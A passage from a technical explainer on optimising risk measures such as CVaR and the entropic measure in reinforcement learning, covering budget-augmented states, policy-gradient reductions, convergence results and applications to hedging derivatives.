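for some λ. The limit λ → 0 gives the mean and λ → ∞ gives the worst possible outcome. Negative values of λ describe a decision maker who likes risk.

Every OCE with an increasing, concave utility meets the conditions. Relevance holds because an OCE never exceeds the mean. The entropic measure is therefore the only time-consistent OCE apart from the two limits.

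The proof starts with a coin toss that wins or loses a small amount ε. Adding some sure payment η gives this toss a score of zero, and for some λ the entropic measure gives the same score. By time consistency, a series of such tosses, each with its payment η, also scores zero at any length, even if the player stops according to a rule based on past results. With small enough tosses and a suitable stopping rule, the player's final wealth can approximate any bounded gamble as closely as desired. The two measures agree on every such series, so they agree on every bounded gamble.

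The theorem assumes that new random information arrives at every step. CVaR can still be consistent in particular environments, such as one where nothing random happens before the last decision.

Kupper and Schachermayer also show that, when cash invariance is not required, the time-consistent measures satisfying some continuity conditions are exactly the ordinary certainty equivalents, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). These are usually not cash-invariant. OCEs are, but they are usually not time-consistent. Only the linear and exponential utilities give both properties.

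A policy can ignore past rewards only if both properties hold. Someone who maximises the expected square root of final wealth can work backwards from the last decision, but the state has to include current wealth, because a rich person should accept some bets that a poor person should refuse.

### Why the entropic measure needs no memory

Let W be the rewards collected so far and Z the rewards still to come. By the tower property,

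E[exp(−λ(W + Z))] = E[ exp(−λW) · E[exp(−λZ) | information now] ]

The agent wants this expectation to be as small as possible. Past rewards only multiply the inner expectation by a positive number, so the action that minimises it is the same for every W. By cash invariance, the score of the whole return, given what the agent knows now, is W plus the score of Z. The Bellman equation for the entropic measure therefore needs only the ordinary state:

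V(s) = max over actions of −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λ(r + V(s′)))]

In the two-state example, the gamble scores 0.87 at λ = 1 and 0.62 at λ = 2, so it beats the sure 0.5 after either first reward. Above λ ≈ 2.67, the sure 0.5 is better after either first reward.

The coefficient of risk aversion, −u″/u′, is constant only for the exponential utility, where it is λ, and the linear utility, where it is zero. With any other utility, past gains and losses move the decision maker to a part of the utility curve where their risk aversion is different. Under the "truncated entropy" with λ = 0.1, for instance, the coefficient is 0.1 for gains but 0.05 at a loss of 10.

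### Adding the remaining budget to the state

For other OCEs, one extra number is enough. The agent starts with a budget b, the cash variable of the OCE, and subtracts every reward from it. The augmented state is the ordinary state together with this remaining budget:

- at the start, b_1 = b;
- after each reward, b_{h+1} = b_h − r_h;
- every step pays zero except the last, step H, which pays u(r_H − b_H).

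By the last step, the agent has subtracted all earlier rewards from b, so r_H − b_H equals R − b, where R is the return. For a fixed b, maximising the expected payment is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable b, the solution to this problem also maximises the OCE of the return over all policies, including those that remember the entire history.

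The proof swaps two maximisations. Let π denote a policy and R_π its return. The highest possible OCE is

max over π of max over b of { b + E[u(R_π − b)] } = max over b of { b + max over π of E[u(R_π − b)] }

The order of the maxima does not matter because both sides equal the highest value over all pairs of π and b. The inner maximum on the right is an expected-reward problem on the augmented state, which includes the remaining budget. By a standard theorem, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current augmented state and the step number is optimal for this problem, even among policies that use the earlier history.

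Let b* be the best starting budget and π* an optimal policy for it. The OCE of π* is itself a maximum over b, so it is at least the value at b*:

OCE(R_π*) ≥ b* + E[u(R_π* − b*)]

The right-hand side is the highest OCE of any policy. The OCE of π* cannot exceed that value, so the two are equal. Wang and colleagues assume bounded returns, so the search for b can be limited to a bounded range.

#### The budget in the two-state example

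CVaR at 25% has the utility u(t) = 4 × min(t, 0). Suppose the agent starts with b = 1.5.

After a first reward of 0, the remaining budget is 1.5. The gamble falls 1.5 short with probability 0.25, which gives an expected utility of 0.25 × 4 × (−1.5) = −1.5. The sure amount falls 1 short, which gives −4, so the agent should gamble.

After a first reward of 1, the remaining budget is 0.5. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.25 × 4 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The sure amount meets the budget exactly and has a utility of 0, so the agent should take it.

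The two cases are equally likely, so the total is 1.5 + ½ × (−1.5) + ½ × 0 = 0.75, the optimal CVaR.

Other starting budgets give lower totals. With b = 0.5, the agent takes the sure amount after a reward of 0, and the total is 0.5. As b rises, the total falls to 1/3 at b = 2/3 and then climbs to 0.75 at b = 1.5. For any single policy, the objective has only one peak in b, but here the best policy changes with b, which creates a second peak. A search that moves b in small steps could stop at b = 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest checking a fine grid of budgets instead.

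They also list the best score without memory for several other objectives. The next table compares these with the best possible scores, which follow from the return distributions above.

| Objective | Best without memory | Best with memory |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.0 | 1.125 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.5 | 0.82 |
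| Entropic, λ = 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Entropic, λ = 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

#### Origins of the method

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) introduced the construction for CVaR in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. They minimise costs, so their extra variable is the threshold above which further costs matter. They call it a "sufficient statistic" because it contains everything the decision maker needs to know about the past. Wang and colleagues extended the result from CVaR to every OCE.

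Bäuerle and Ott also allow for discounting, where each step multiplies the weight of later costs by a factor β. The agent then divides the remaining threshold by β after each step. This is enough for CVaR because its utility is two straight lines that meet at zero, so rescaling it does not change the best action. For most other utilities, the agent must also track how many steps have passed.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar statistic to work by Kreps in 1977. The paper calls the running total "stock" and uses it for a wider range of goals, such as keeping several quantities close to a target.

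### Keeping to the original budget

The optimal policy chooses b only once, at the start. In the two-state example, a first reward of 0 leaves a budget of 1.5, so the policy gambles. An agent that recalculated CVaR at 25% at that point would abandon this plan and take the sure 0.5.

Bäuerle and Ott describe a decision maker for whom this is consistent. She expresses her attitude to risk through the budget b instead of the level α, and subtracts each reward from b as it arrives. The rest of her plan is optimal for the new budget at every step, but the corresponding CVaR level changes. After a first reward of 0, for example, she takes the gamble, which beats the sure amount only at levels above 37.5%. She therefore acts as if she had become less cautious than she was at her original level of 25%.

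Cherrat and colleagues point out that a hedger with a CVaR objective becomes risk-neutral once its result is far below the budget, because the utility is linear there. If the price has no trend and trading is costly, a risk-neutral desk stops trading. A CVaR-optimal policy could therefore leave a large position unhedged after a bad enough loss, when a risk manager would want to reduce it.

The opposite problem arises when the desk is far ahead. A surplus doesn't improve CVaR, so once no remaining outcome can fall below the budget, every action is equally good. Bäuerle and Ott give a two-step example using the CVaR of costs at the 50% level and a discount factor of β = 0.4. A free first action leads with probability one half to a trap that costs 1 at the next step, or 0.4 after discounting. If the agent avoids the trap, it can finish at no cost or incur a needless cost of 0.5. Both plans have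 a CVaR of 0.4, because the trap alone makes up the worst half of outcomes. Mixing CVaR with the mean removes this indifference.

A bank that finds such commitments unacceptable can choose an objective that is consistent by construction, such as one that applies the risk measure again at every step, but it will then be solving a different problem.

### Continuous time

In continuous time, a partial differential equation replaces the Bellman equation. *On the dynamic representation of some time-inconsistent risk measures* (Backhoff Veraguas and Tangpi, 2016) shows how to use such equations to compute the OCE of a given payoff, even when the OCE is not time-consistent. *Stochastic Control of Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Backhoff Veraguas, Reppen and Tangpi, 2022) adds the choice of a policy.

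Their extra state variable is a weight z from the dual formula, in which an imaginary opponent makes bad scenarios more likely. Translated to gains, the value at time t in state y is

V(t, y, z) = sup over b and policies of { bz + E[u(X − b)] }

where X is the final payoff. The weight starts at z = 1, which gives the OCE. As time passes, the opponent chooses how z responds to the random movements of the state, keeping its average constant, and its final value is the weight of that scenario. The value function therefore solves the equation of a game between the decision maker and the opponent, known as a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman–Isaacs equation.

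For CVaR, a weight of z changes the level from α to αz. The two-state example shows the same effect in discrete time. One worst-case distribution for the optimal policy doubles the probability of a first reward of 0, so the level after that reward rises from 25% to 50%. At 50%, the gamble scores 0.75 and the sure amount scores 0.5, so choosing the gamble agrees with the plan.

Backhoff Veraguas and colleagues also prove that policies based only on the time and the current state do as well as policies that use the whole history, if the payoff depends only on the final state. If rewards arrive along the way, the state must include their running total, as in discrete time.

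Their theorem requires that the policy affect only the state's average direction of movement, not the size of its random fluctuations. This excludes the standard hedging problem, because the number of shares a bank holds determines how strongly its profit and loss fluctuate. They prove that the equation has only one solution in a large class of functions when the opponent's weights are bounded, as they are for CVaR, and the payoff grows at most linearly. Without such a result, a numerical method could converge to a solution other than the true value.

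### What a hedging network needs to see

For a bank hedging an option, the rewards collected so far are its accumulated profit and loss. The original deep hedging networks take market information and the previous position as inputs. These are enough to determine the best hedge under the entropic measure, as long as the market information includes everything relevant to future prices and the option's payout. The best hedge under CVaR and most other OCEs also depends on the accumulated profit and loss.

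The current price and position do not determine the profit or loss so far. Suppose a bank holds half a share when the stock is at 100. If the price rises to 110, the bank buys another 0.2 shares, and if the price then returns to 100, it sells them at a loss of 2. If the price instead stays at 100 throughout, the bank loses nothing but ends with the same half share at the same price.

A network that receives the full price history could in principle compute the profit and loss, because a deterministic policy's past holdings are a function of past prices. A recurrent network such as an LSTM could keep a running total of it. But either network would have to learn a complicated calculation that the simulator already performs, so adding the running profit and loss as an input is easier. The network does not also need b as an input, because b is the same on every path and training can absorb it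 into the weights.

The raw total can be misleading, because gains on the shares usually come with a larger expected payout on the option. When they compute the optimal CVaR hedge by dynamic programming, Cherrat and colleagues therefore use a "cushion":

cushion = b − (accumulated cash flows + market value of the shares − Black–Scholes value of the option)

A positive cushion means the bank is behind its budget. The Black–Scholes value does not need to be the correct price of the option, because any formula that equals the payout on the last day leads to the same optimal hedge. A network given the price, the date and the running profit and loss can learn this correction itself.

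A missing input matters more when the result so far varies widely between paths that reach the same price and position. If the hedge is nearly exact, gains on the shares offset changes in the option's value, and the cushion hardly moves. The missing input should matter more when trading is infrequent or expensive, or when prices jump. In the simulated markets of Cherrat and colleagues, the optimal CVaR hedge depended on past profit and loss. A hedge that applied CVaR afresh on every date, using only the market state and the position, scored 8.4% worse than the optimum. The best hedge with those two inputs would do at least as well, so in that test the lack of memory worsened the score by at most 8.4%.

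In deep hedging, it is easy to overlook the performance lost when the network's inputs omit the running profit and loss. Backpropagation through the total profit and loss works with any set of inputs, and training settles on a good policy for the inputs available. Comparing the test scores of two networks, one with the running profit and loss as an input and one without, directly measures the lost performance.

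The best action can also depend on the start date, even when the objective is cash-invariant. *Deep Bellman Hedging* notes that cash invariance makes the best action independent of current wealth, but the paper measures risk anew on each date. When a bank instead applies an OCE once to the total, only wealth from before the start is irrelevant. A bank halfway through hedging a thirty-day option may therefore need a different position from a bank that has just sold an identical option with fifteen days left. Under the entropic measure, their best hedges are the same if both banks currently have the same holding.

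## Can ordinary policy-gradient algorithms optimise the objective?

Standard reinforcement learning software can optimise an OCE if the program changes the reward and adds one input to the state. With the cash variable b fixed, the objective is an expected value, which REINFORCE, natural policy gradient and PPO can maximise without derivatives of the environment. Finding b is harder. Alternating between optimising b and optimising the policy is simple and never lowers the objective if each step is exact, but it can stop at a poor policy. Training from many starting values of b avoids this problem but takes longer.

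### Changing the environment instead of the algorithm

For a fixed b, the agent sees the augmented state and receives u(R − b) at the end of the episode, where R is the return. A program can make this change in a thin layer between the environment and the learning algorithm:

```
at the start of an episode:
    budget = b
    pass the first state and the budget to the agent
after each action:
    r, next state = environment(action)
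    budget = budget − r
    reward = u(−budget) if the episode is over, otherwise 0
    pass the next state, the budget and the reward to the agent
```

At the end of the episode, the budget equals b − R, so the final reward is u(R − b). The environment only has to return rewards and states.

Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization*, make the same change after each episode. Their program, ROSA, collects ordinary episodes, adds the running total to every state, replaces the rewards with a single reward at the end, and passes the result to an unmodified learning algorithm. They tested it with four such algorithms.

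REINFORCE computes the score-function gradient of the OCE objective on the modified environment. PPO's critic estimates the expected final utility from each augmented state. Natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by the change in action probabilities rather than the change in weights. If the policy is a table of probabilities, each update multiplies the probability of an action by exp(ηQ), where Q is the expected final utility after that action and η is the step size, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

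The reduction also applies beyond OCEs. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes it for any risk measure that equals an expected value minimised over some list of parameters. Each choice of parameters gives one risk-neutral problem.

A single payment at the end makes it harder to tell which actions caused the result. Bisi and colleagues measured this effect by training agents on plain expected return, with and without the modification. On a small task of steering a point to a target, the delayed reward and extra inputs slowed learning slightly. The slowdown was smaller for PPO and the similar algorithm TRPO than for two algorithms that reuse old data, perhaps because PPO and TRPO include a mechanism for assigning credit to individual steps. On a simulated hopping robot, training with the modification also took more samples, but the learning curve stayed reasonably close to the original.

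A program can also spread the reward over the episode. If the agent receives the change in u(−budget) at each step, these rewards add up to u(R − b) − u(−b). The second term is constant for fixed b, so the best policy is the same.

### Alternating between b and the policy

Let R_n be the return of the current policy and b_n its best cash variable. If the learning algorithm finds a new policy, with return R_{n+1}, whose expected utility at b_n is at least as high, then

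OCE(R_{n+1}) ≥ b_n + E[u(R_{n+1} − b_n)] ≥ b_n + E[u(R_n − b_n)] = OCE(R_n)

The first inequality holds because the OCE is a maximum over b, and b_n is only one candidate. The second holds because the learning algorithm has found a better policy for b_n. No round can therefore reduce the OCE. The program then computes the best b for the new policy and repeats.

The expression b_n + E[u(R − b_n)] is the same lower bound on the OCE that justified keeping b fixed in a gradient step. Cherrat and colleagues build their hedging algorithms on this bound. Optimisation researchers call the general technique of maximising such a bound minorise–maximise.

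The argument requires b to be the best value for the current policy. In the two-state environment from the previous section, with CVaR at the 25% level, the optimal policy gambles after a first reward of 0 and takes the sure amount after a first reward of 1. Its CVaR is 0.75, with b = 1.5. If the program wrongly used b = 0.5, this policy would score 0.25 and the policy that always takes the sure amount would score 0.5. Switching to the second policy would look like an improvement but would lower the CVaR from 0.75 to 0.5.

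Finding b takes little computation. For CVaR, b is a quantile of the returns in the latest batch, and for mean minus variance it is their average. The entropic measure requires no search over b, because b only multiplies exp(−λR) by a constant and the same policy is best for every b. Cherrat and colleagues recompute b every m gradient steps. A smaller m keeps b closer to the current quantile but gives the policy less time to improve before b changes. Deep hedging instead takes gradient steps in b and the network weights simultaneously.

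The guarantee is weaker in practice because a few noisy gradient steps may reduce the expected utility, and the quantile is estimated from a finite batch. Bisi and colleagues claim convergence only to a local optimum, and they expect the optimum that training reaches to depend more on the initial policy than on errors in b.

Changing b also changes the reward for the same episode, which can destabilise algorithms that learn from stored data. Bisi and colleagues suggest storing the original rewards and recomputing the final reward with the current b, or giving b to the agent as an input. If the state includes the remaining budget, as in the program above, the reward is a fixed function of the state, and changing b changes only the starting state of each episode.

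#### Tests beyond toy problems

*A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2018) used alternation before ROSA did, to maximise the mean minus c times the variance. According to Bisi and colleagues, ROSA reduces to that method when its policy updates use REINFORCE.

The paper compares ROSA with methods designed for particular risk measures on a trading task built from daily S&P index values from the 1980s to 2019. In each 49-day episode, the agent could buy, sell or stay flat, and it observed its position, the time left and recent prices. After 15 million samples, ROSA with TRPO had better combinations of mean and variance than the specialised methods, and it learned faster and more steadily on CVaR. Much of this advantage may come from TRPO, since the older mean-variance method is ROSA with a simpler learning algorithm. The paper describes no separate test period,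 so the better optimisation may not lead to better trading on new data.

On two simulated walking robots with random disturbances to their movements, ROSA improved steadily on most objectives, and the specialised methods performed so poorly that Bisi and colleagues left them out of the plots. CVaR was the hardest objective. On one of the robots, PPO and TRPO had difficulty optimising it at the higher level of risk aversion. The risk-averse agents tended to explore too little and sometimes settled on poor policies.

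In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) also search for the cash variable b in a loop around an unmodified PPO solver, but by small gradient steps. They prove convergence to an approximate stationary point, and they acknowledge that each update of b needs an approximately optimal policy, which makes the method computationally demanding. Unlike the objective here, theirs applies the OCE to the rewards of individual steps rather than to their total. For fixed b, the agent therefore receives b + u(r − b) at each step and needs no running total. A per-step objective is convenient for limiting a robot's speed at every moment, but for a bank it would penalise daily losses on shares even when the option offsets them.

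### How alternation gets stuck

The two-state environment has a bad local optimum. The following calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, uses CVaR at the 25% level, for which u(t) = 4 × min(t, 0).

Suppose the current policy always takes the sure 0.5. Its return is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so the best b and the CVaR are both 0.5. The program then holds b at 0.5 and optimises the policy. Since u is never positive, no policy can score above 0.5 at this b, and the current policy already scores 0.5. Recomputing b gives 0.5 again, so neither step changes anything, although a CVaR of 0.75 is attainable.

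Updating both variables together does not help. Let p be the probability of gambling after a first reward of 0, and let b = 0.5 + e. The gamble then falls short of the budget by 0.5 + e with probability 1/4, and the sure amount falls short by e. For e between 0 and 0.5, a first reward of 1 never leads to a shortfall, so

value = 0.5 + e − 2 × [ p × (0.5 + e)/4 + (1 − p) × e ] = 0.5 − e − 0.25p + 1.5pe

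Starting from p = 0 and e = 0, a small increase in either variable lowers the value. Increasing both makes the term 1.5pe positive, but for small changes it is much smaller than the losses. Making e negative also lowers the value, because it reduces b without avoiding any shortfall. The starting point is therefore a local maximum, and joint gradient ascent stays there.

The formula gives a score of 1/3 for every p at e = 1/6, where b is 2/3. Any gradual path from b = 0.5 to the optimum at b = 1.5 must pass through b = 2/3, so the score has to fall from 0.5 to 1/3 before it can rise to 0.75.

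The OCE itself has this dip, so the trap would remain even if the program found the best b instantly after every change in the policy. If the agent takes the sure amount after a first reward of 1, the CVaR is the larger of 0.5 − 0.25p and 1.25p − 0.5:

| Probability of gambling after a first reward of 0 | Best b | CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.33 |
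| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

As shown earlier, a random mixture of policies cannot beat the best policy in it, and here most mixtures are worse than both policies they combine. A policy gradient method normally starts with random actions and changes their probabilities gradually, so it has to cross this dip in the objective. An untrained network that chooses each action half the time starts on the worse policy's side of the dip, and alternation leads it to the CVaR of 0.5.

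Bisi and colleagues suggest starting from a trained risk-neutral policy to counter the lack of exploration. In this environment, the risk-neutral policy always gambles, and every b from 1 to 1.5 is optimal for it. If b is above 1, the next policy update switches to the sure amount after a first reward of 1 and reaches the optimum. If b is exactly 1, both actions are equally good after that reward, and the program may stay at 0.5.

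Hedging is less prone to this problem because a bank can hold half a position instead of choosing at random between a full position and none. If holdings are continuous, trading costs are convex and trades do not move prices, the objective is jointly concave in b and the holdings, so every local maximum is global. Fixed fees or whole-lot trading remove this concavity, so the objective can again have lower local maxima.

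### Training from every starting budget

Wang and colleagues avoid the trap by choosing b only after the policy has learned what to do with many different budgets. Their policy-gradient method, Algorithm 2 in the paper, works as follows:

```
choose a finite list B of starting budgets
for rounds k = 1, ..., K:
    run episodes of the modified environment,
        drawing each starting budget from B with equal probability
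    update the policy with REINFORCE, natural policy gradient or PPO
    for each b in B:
        estimate V(b), the policy's expected final utility from budget b
    b_k = the b in B with the largest b + V(b)
return the policy and its starting budget b_k
```

One policy covers all the budgets because the remaining budget is part of its input. The two-state environment has five possible returns, which can serve as the list B. The next table shows what a fully trained policy would do from each starting budget under CVaR at 25%.

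| Starting budget b | After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 1 | b + V(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | Either | 0 |
| 0.5 | Sure 0.5 | Either | 0.5 |
| 1 | Gamble | Either | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Gamble | Sure 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | Gamble | Gamble | −1 |

The program picks b = 1.5, the optimal budget. Alternation never reaches this budget from b = 0.5, because it trains only on the budget that is best for the current policy. With the full list, a fifth of the episodes start from 1.5, no matter how badly the policy performs from that budget at first.

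#### The convergence theorem

The theorem assumes that the return can take only finitely many values and that B contains them. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let N be the number of budgets in B, and let M be the largest absolute value of u between −1 and 1. M is 1 for the mean, 1/α for CVaR and 1 + c for mean minus c times the variance. Let G be a bound on the scaled total shortfall of the underlying algorithm over K rounds, meaning how far its policies fall below the optimum on the modified environment, averaged over starting budgets. Let ε_k be the average error of the estimates V(b) in round k. Then

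sum over k of (best OCE − OCE of policy k) ≤ N × ( M × G + 2 × sum over k of ε_k )

The factor N arises because the underlying algorithm guarantees a small average shortfall over all N budgets, but only the shortfall at the best budget matters. No shortfall is negative, so the one at the best budget is at most the sum of all N shortfalls, which is N times the average.

For natural policy gradient with a table of probabilities and exact values of Q, G is of the order of the number of steps in an episode and does not grow with the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round falls in proportion to 1/K. With networks and samples, the bound falls only in proportion to 1/√K and leaves a remainder that depends on the approximation errors. Wang and colleagues describe these as the first such guarantees for risk-sensitive policy gradients. Earlier results covered only local optima or gave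 no rate.

The theorem's guarantee is only as strong as the underlying algorithm's, so it is of little help for PPO with a large network, which generally has not been proven to reach the optimum.

It also needs the best starting budget to be in B. This always holds for CVaR, because a quantile of the return can be chosen from the possible returns. For smooth utilities, the best budget may not be a possible return. For example, a coin toss that pays 0 or 1 has a best b of about 0.38 under the exponential utility with λ = 1. Adding a fine grid of budgets to B solves this, but increases N.

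#### The improvement theorem

The largest value of b + V(b) over the starting budgets b in B, with exact values of V, is a lower bound on the best OCE the current policy can achieve from those budgets. According to a second theorem, this bound falls by at most N × ε_k in round k. Unlike the bound used in alternation, it takes all the starting budgets into account in every round.

The stated conditions do not quite support this result, because they require only that the average value over all budgets does not fall by more than ε_k. An update could meet this requirement and still reduce the bound if it raised the value for most budgets but lowered it for the best one. The result does hold if no budget loses value. Natural policy gradient with exact values meets this stronger condition, because every update shifts probability towards the better actions in every augmented state.

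### An optimistic alternative

Wang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 uses optimistic value estimates rather than a policy gradient. It maintains an estimate V̂(b) of the best achievable expected utility from each budget b, and deliberately sets it too high where data are scarce. In each round it picks the b with the largest b + V̂(b), runs one episode from that budget and updates the estimate. If the estimate was too high, the new data help to correct it.

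If V̂ is never below the true optimum, the best OCE is at most b_k + V̂(b_k). The policy in round k has an OCE of at least b_k + V_k(b_k), where V_k is its true expected utility. Its shortfall from the best OCE is therefore at most V̂(b_k) − V_k(b_k).

With UCB-VI, a standard optimistic algorithm for environments with finitely many states and actions, the total shortfall over K episodes is at most of the order of

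M × √(S × A × H × K)

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. There is no factor N and no need for discrete returns. The budget changes by a known rule, so the algorithm only has to learn how the original environment behaves, and each observed transition is informative for every budget. The search over b has several peaks, but a grid with a spacing of about 1/K is fine enough.

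For CVaR at the 10% level, M is 10, so the same bound on the average shortfall requires 100 times as many episodes as it does for the mean. Under extra conditions, including that the return has a continuous distribution, Wang and colleagues reduce the factor 1/α to 1/√α, so the 10% level requires only 10 times as many episodes as the mean. They extend the method to some environments with very many states, but one of the algorithms for this is too slow to run in practice.

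### Results on the two-state problem

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the two-state environment, using UCB-VI for Algorithm 1 and natural policy gradient for Algorithm 2. The table gives averages over ten runs with 95% confidence intervals, next to the best possible scores with and without memory.

| Objective | Best without memory | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
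| CVaR at 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.75 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.0 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 1.125 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.95 | 1.07 ± 0.01 | 1.06 ± 0.01 | 1.07 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 0.5 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Entropic, λ = 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 ± 0.01 | 1.23 ± 0.03 | 1.25 |
| Entropic, λ = 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.91 |

Both methods beat every policy without memory on the four objectives where memory helps, and roughly matched the best score on the two entropic objectives, where memory does not help. Algorithm 2 was less reliable on CVaR at 25% and on the mean minus twice the variance. The paper does not report individual runs, but the averages and intervals in the table are close to what they would be if two of the ten runs had ended at the memoryless score of 0.5.

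In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used neural networks for the policy and the critic, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and trained them on CVaR at 25%. They ran Algorithm 2 five times with each of three algorithms, REINFORCE and two versions of PPO. All three first levelled off at a memoryless policy with a CVaR of about 0.5 after about 2,000 steps, then reached the optimum of 0.75 after about 8,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that memoryless policies are local optima that are easier to learn, which fits the calculation above.

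Training was less stable and often diverged when the policy network received the budget as a single number, so Wang and colleagues gave the network a separate input for each possible budget, set to 1 for the current budget and 0 for the rest. They also added a penalty that stopped the policy from becoming nearly deterministic too early, because the gradient almost vanishes when it does.

The test problem has two states and one real decision between two actions, so there are only four deterministic policies, and a person can find the best one by hand. The experiments do not include the alternating method, so they do not directly measure how often it would have failed.

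It is also unclear how well Algorithm 2 would work for hedging. A profit and loss between −20 and 5, rounded to the nearest 0.01, has 2,501 possible values. With one budget for each value, the theorem's bound would be 2,501 times the average shortfall, and the network would need 2,501 inputs for the budget alone. A coarser grid would reduce both numbers but add rounding error. Wang and colleagues leave larger tasks, such as robotics and the fine-tuning of language models, to future work.

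## What changes if risk is measured at every step?

If an agent applies an OCE at every step, instead of once to the total return, a Bellman equation holds again on the ordinary state. The policy no longer needs the running profit and loss, and a plan that is best today stays best tomorrow. But the agent now maximises a different objective, which is usually more cautious and can depend on how often the agent acts.

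At the end of an episode no rewards remain, so the value is zero. Working backwards, the recursive objective gives each earlier state the value

V(s) = max over actions of OCE( r + V(s′) )

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. For a fixed policy over three steps, the score is OCE(r₁ + OCE(r₂ + OCE(r₃))), and each inner OCE uses the information available at that step. Xu and colleagues study this objective for the whole family of OCEs.

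The backward calculation is valid because an OCE is monotone. A higher value in a later state can never lower the value of an earlier one, so the agent can make the last decisions first. Because an OCE is also cash invariant, the rewards collected so far add the same amount to the score of every action, and the agent doesn't need to remember them.

Ruszczyński (2010) proved that any time-consistent score for a stream of rewards must have this nested form, provided that a reward the agent already knows counts at face value and a stream of zeros scores zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) relies on this theorem.

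In the two-state environment, the agent receives a random first reward and then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble. This example shows how much the objectives can differ.

| Policy | Static CVaR at 25% | Recursive CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble only after a first reward of 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The gamble has a CVaR of 0, so under the second policy a first reward of 0 leads to a total value of 0. This happens half the time, which covers the entire worst quarter of outcomes, so the step-by-step score is 0. The static score is higher because the total reward is 0 in only one episode in eight.

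The dual formula shows why recursive CVaR is more cautious than static CVaR. Under static CVaR at level α, the imaginary opponent can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most 1/α. Under recursive CVaR, the opponent can apply a factor of up to 1/α at every step, so over thirty steps at the 50% level, the limit for the episode rises from 2 to 2³⁰, or about a billion. The static and recursive scores are equal for the mean and the entropic measure, which are time-consistent.

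### One policy for every portfolio

The original deep hedging method trains a network for one starting portfolio and one starting market. After a new trade or a large market move, the bank has to retrain it, perhaps every day. In *Deep Bellman Hedging* (2022, last revised 2024), Buehler and colleagues use the recursive objective to train one policy for any portfolio and market similar to those in the bank's past.

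The state consists of the current portfolio z and the market m. The action a lists how many units of each hedging instrument to buy. The value function satisfies

V(z, m) = max over a of OCE( R + β V(z′, m′) )

where R is the day's profit, β the one-day discount factor, m′ tomorrow's market and z′ tomorrow's portfolio, including the new trades. There is no final date.

The profit R is the change in the official book value of the portfolio and the new hedges, plus any cash they pay, minus trading costs. Cash payments alone would give the networks little to learn from, because a one-month option pays out at most once. With this choice of R, V measures the difference between the portfolio's risk-adjusted value and its book value.

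A static OCE needs only one cash variable because it scores one distribution. The Bellman equation contains an OCE for every state, each with its own best b, so a neural network b(s) supplies it. (The paper writes this as y(s), with the opposite sign.) Training alternates between an actor step, which improves the policy, and a critic step, which updates the value function:

```
set V = 0 for every state
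repeat:
    actor:  train the policy and the network b(s) to maximise,
            on average over sampled states,
                b(s) + u( R + β V(next state) − b(s) )
    critic: fit a new V(s) to the values of this expression
```

Maximising an average over states is enough if the networks are flexible, because they can then output the best trade and the best b for each state separately. The paper's printed training formulas put R outside the utility function, which would remove the penalty for risk in the day's profit, so the version above follows the paper's definition of the OCE instead.

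Each training example needs only two consecutive days of market history. The program picks a random date and combines the instruments the bank held that day into a new portfolio with random weights. It describes each instrument by its book value and its "Greeks", which measure how the instrument's value responds to changes in prices, volatility and time. These figures add up across a portfolio, so the program can describe the new portfolio on both days without revaluing it. The method needs no market simulator, but the policy will perform poorly if the random portfolios differ too much from real ones.

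A new trade changes the policy's inputs but doesn't require a new policy. Buehler and colleagues still want people to supervise the trained policy in case the market changes abruptly. They report no experiments in this paper, so it gives no evidence of how well one policy would hedge a real derivatives book.

#### When the equation has a solution

Buehler and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one finite solution under two conditions. First, the best one-day OCE must be finite in every state, and limits on trades can ensure this. Second, the discount factor must be below some number β* < 1.

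Let T be the operation that turns a guess for V into the right-hand side of the equation. If two guesses f and g differ by at most d, then f ≤ g + d in every state. By monotonicity and cash invariance,

T f ≤ T(g + d) ≤ T g + β* d

The same holds with f and g exchanged, so each application of T shrinks the largest difference between them to at most β* times its previous size. Applying T repeatedly therefore leads to the same solution from any starting guess.

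The proof covers only value functions that are bounded over all states, which is stricter than the stated condition. A portfolio can grow without limit and its risk can grow with it, so the bank would also have to cap portfolio size. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. At an interest rate of 4% a year, β is about 0.99984 per trading day, so the error bound halves about every 4,400 rounds. The proof gives no guarantee when interest rates are zero or negative. It covers value-at-risk but not the untruncated mean-variance objective, which is not monotone.

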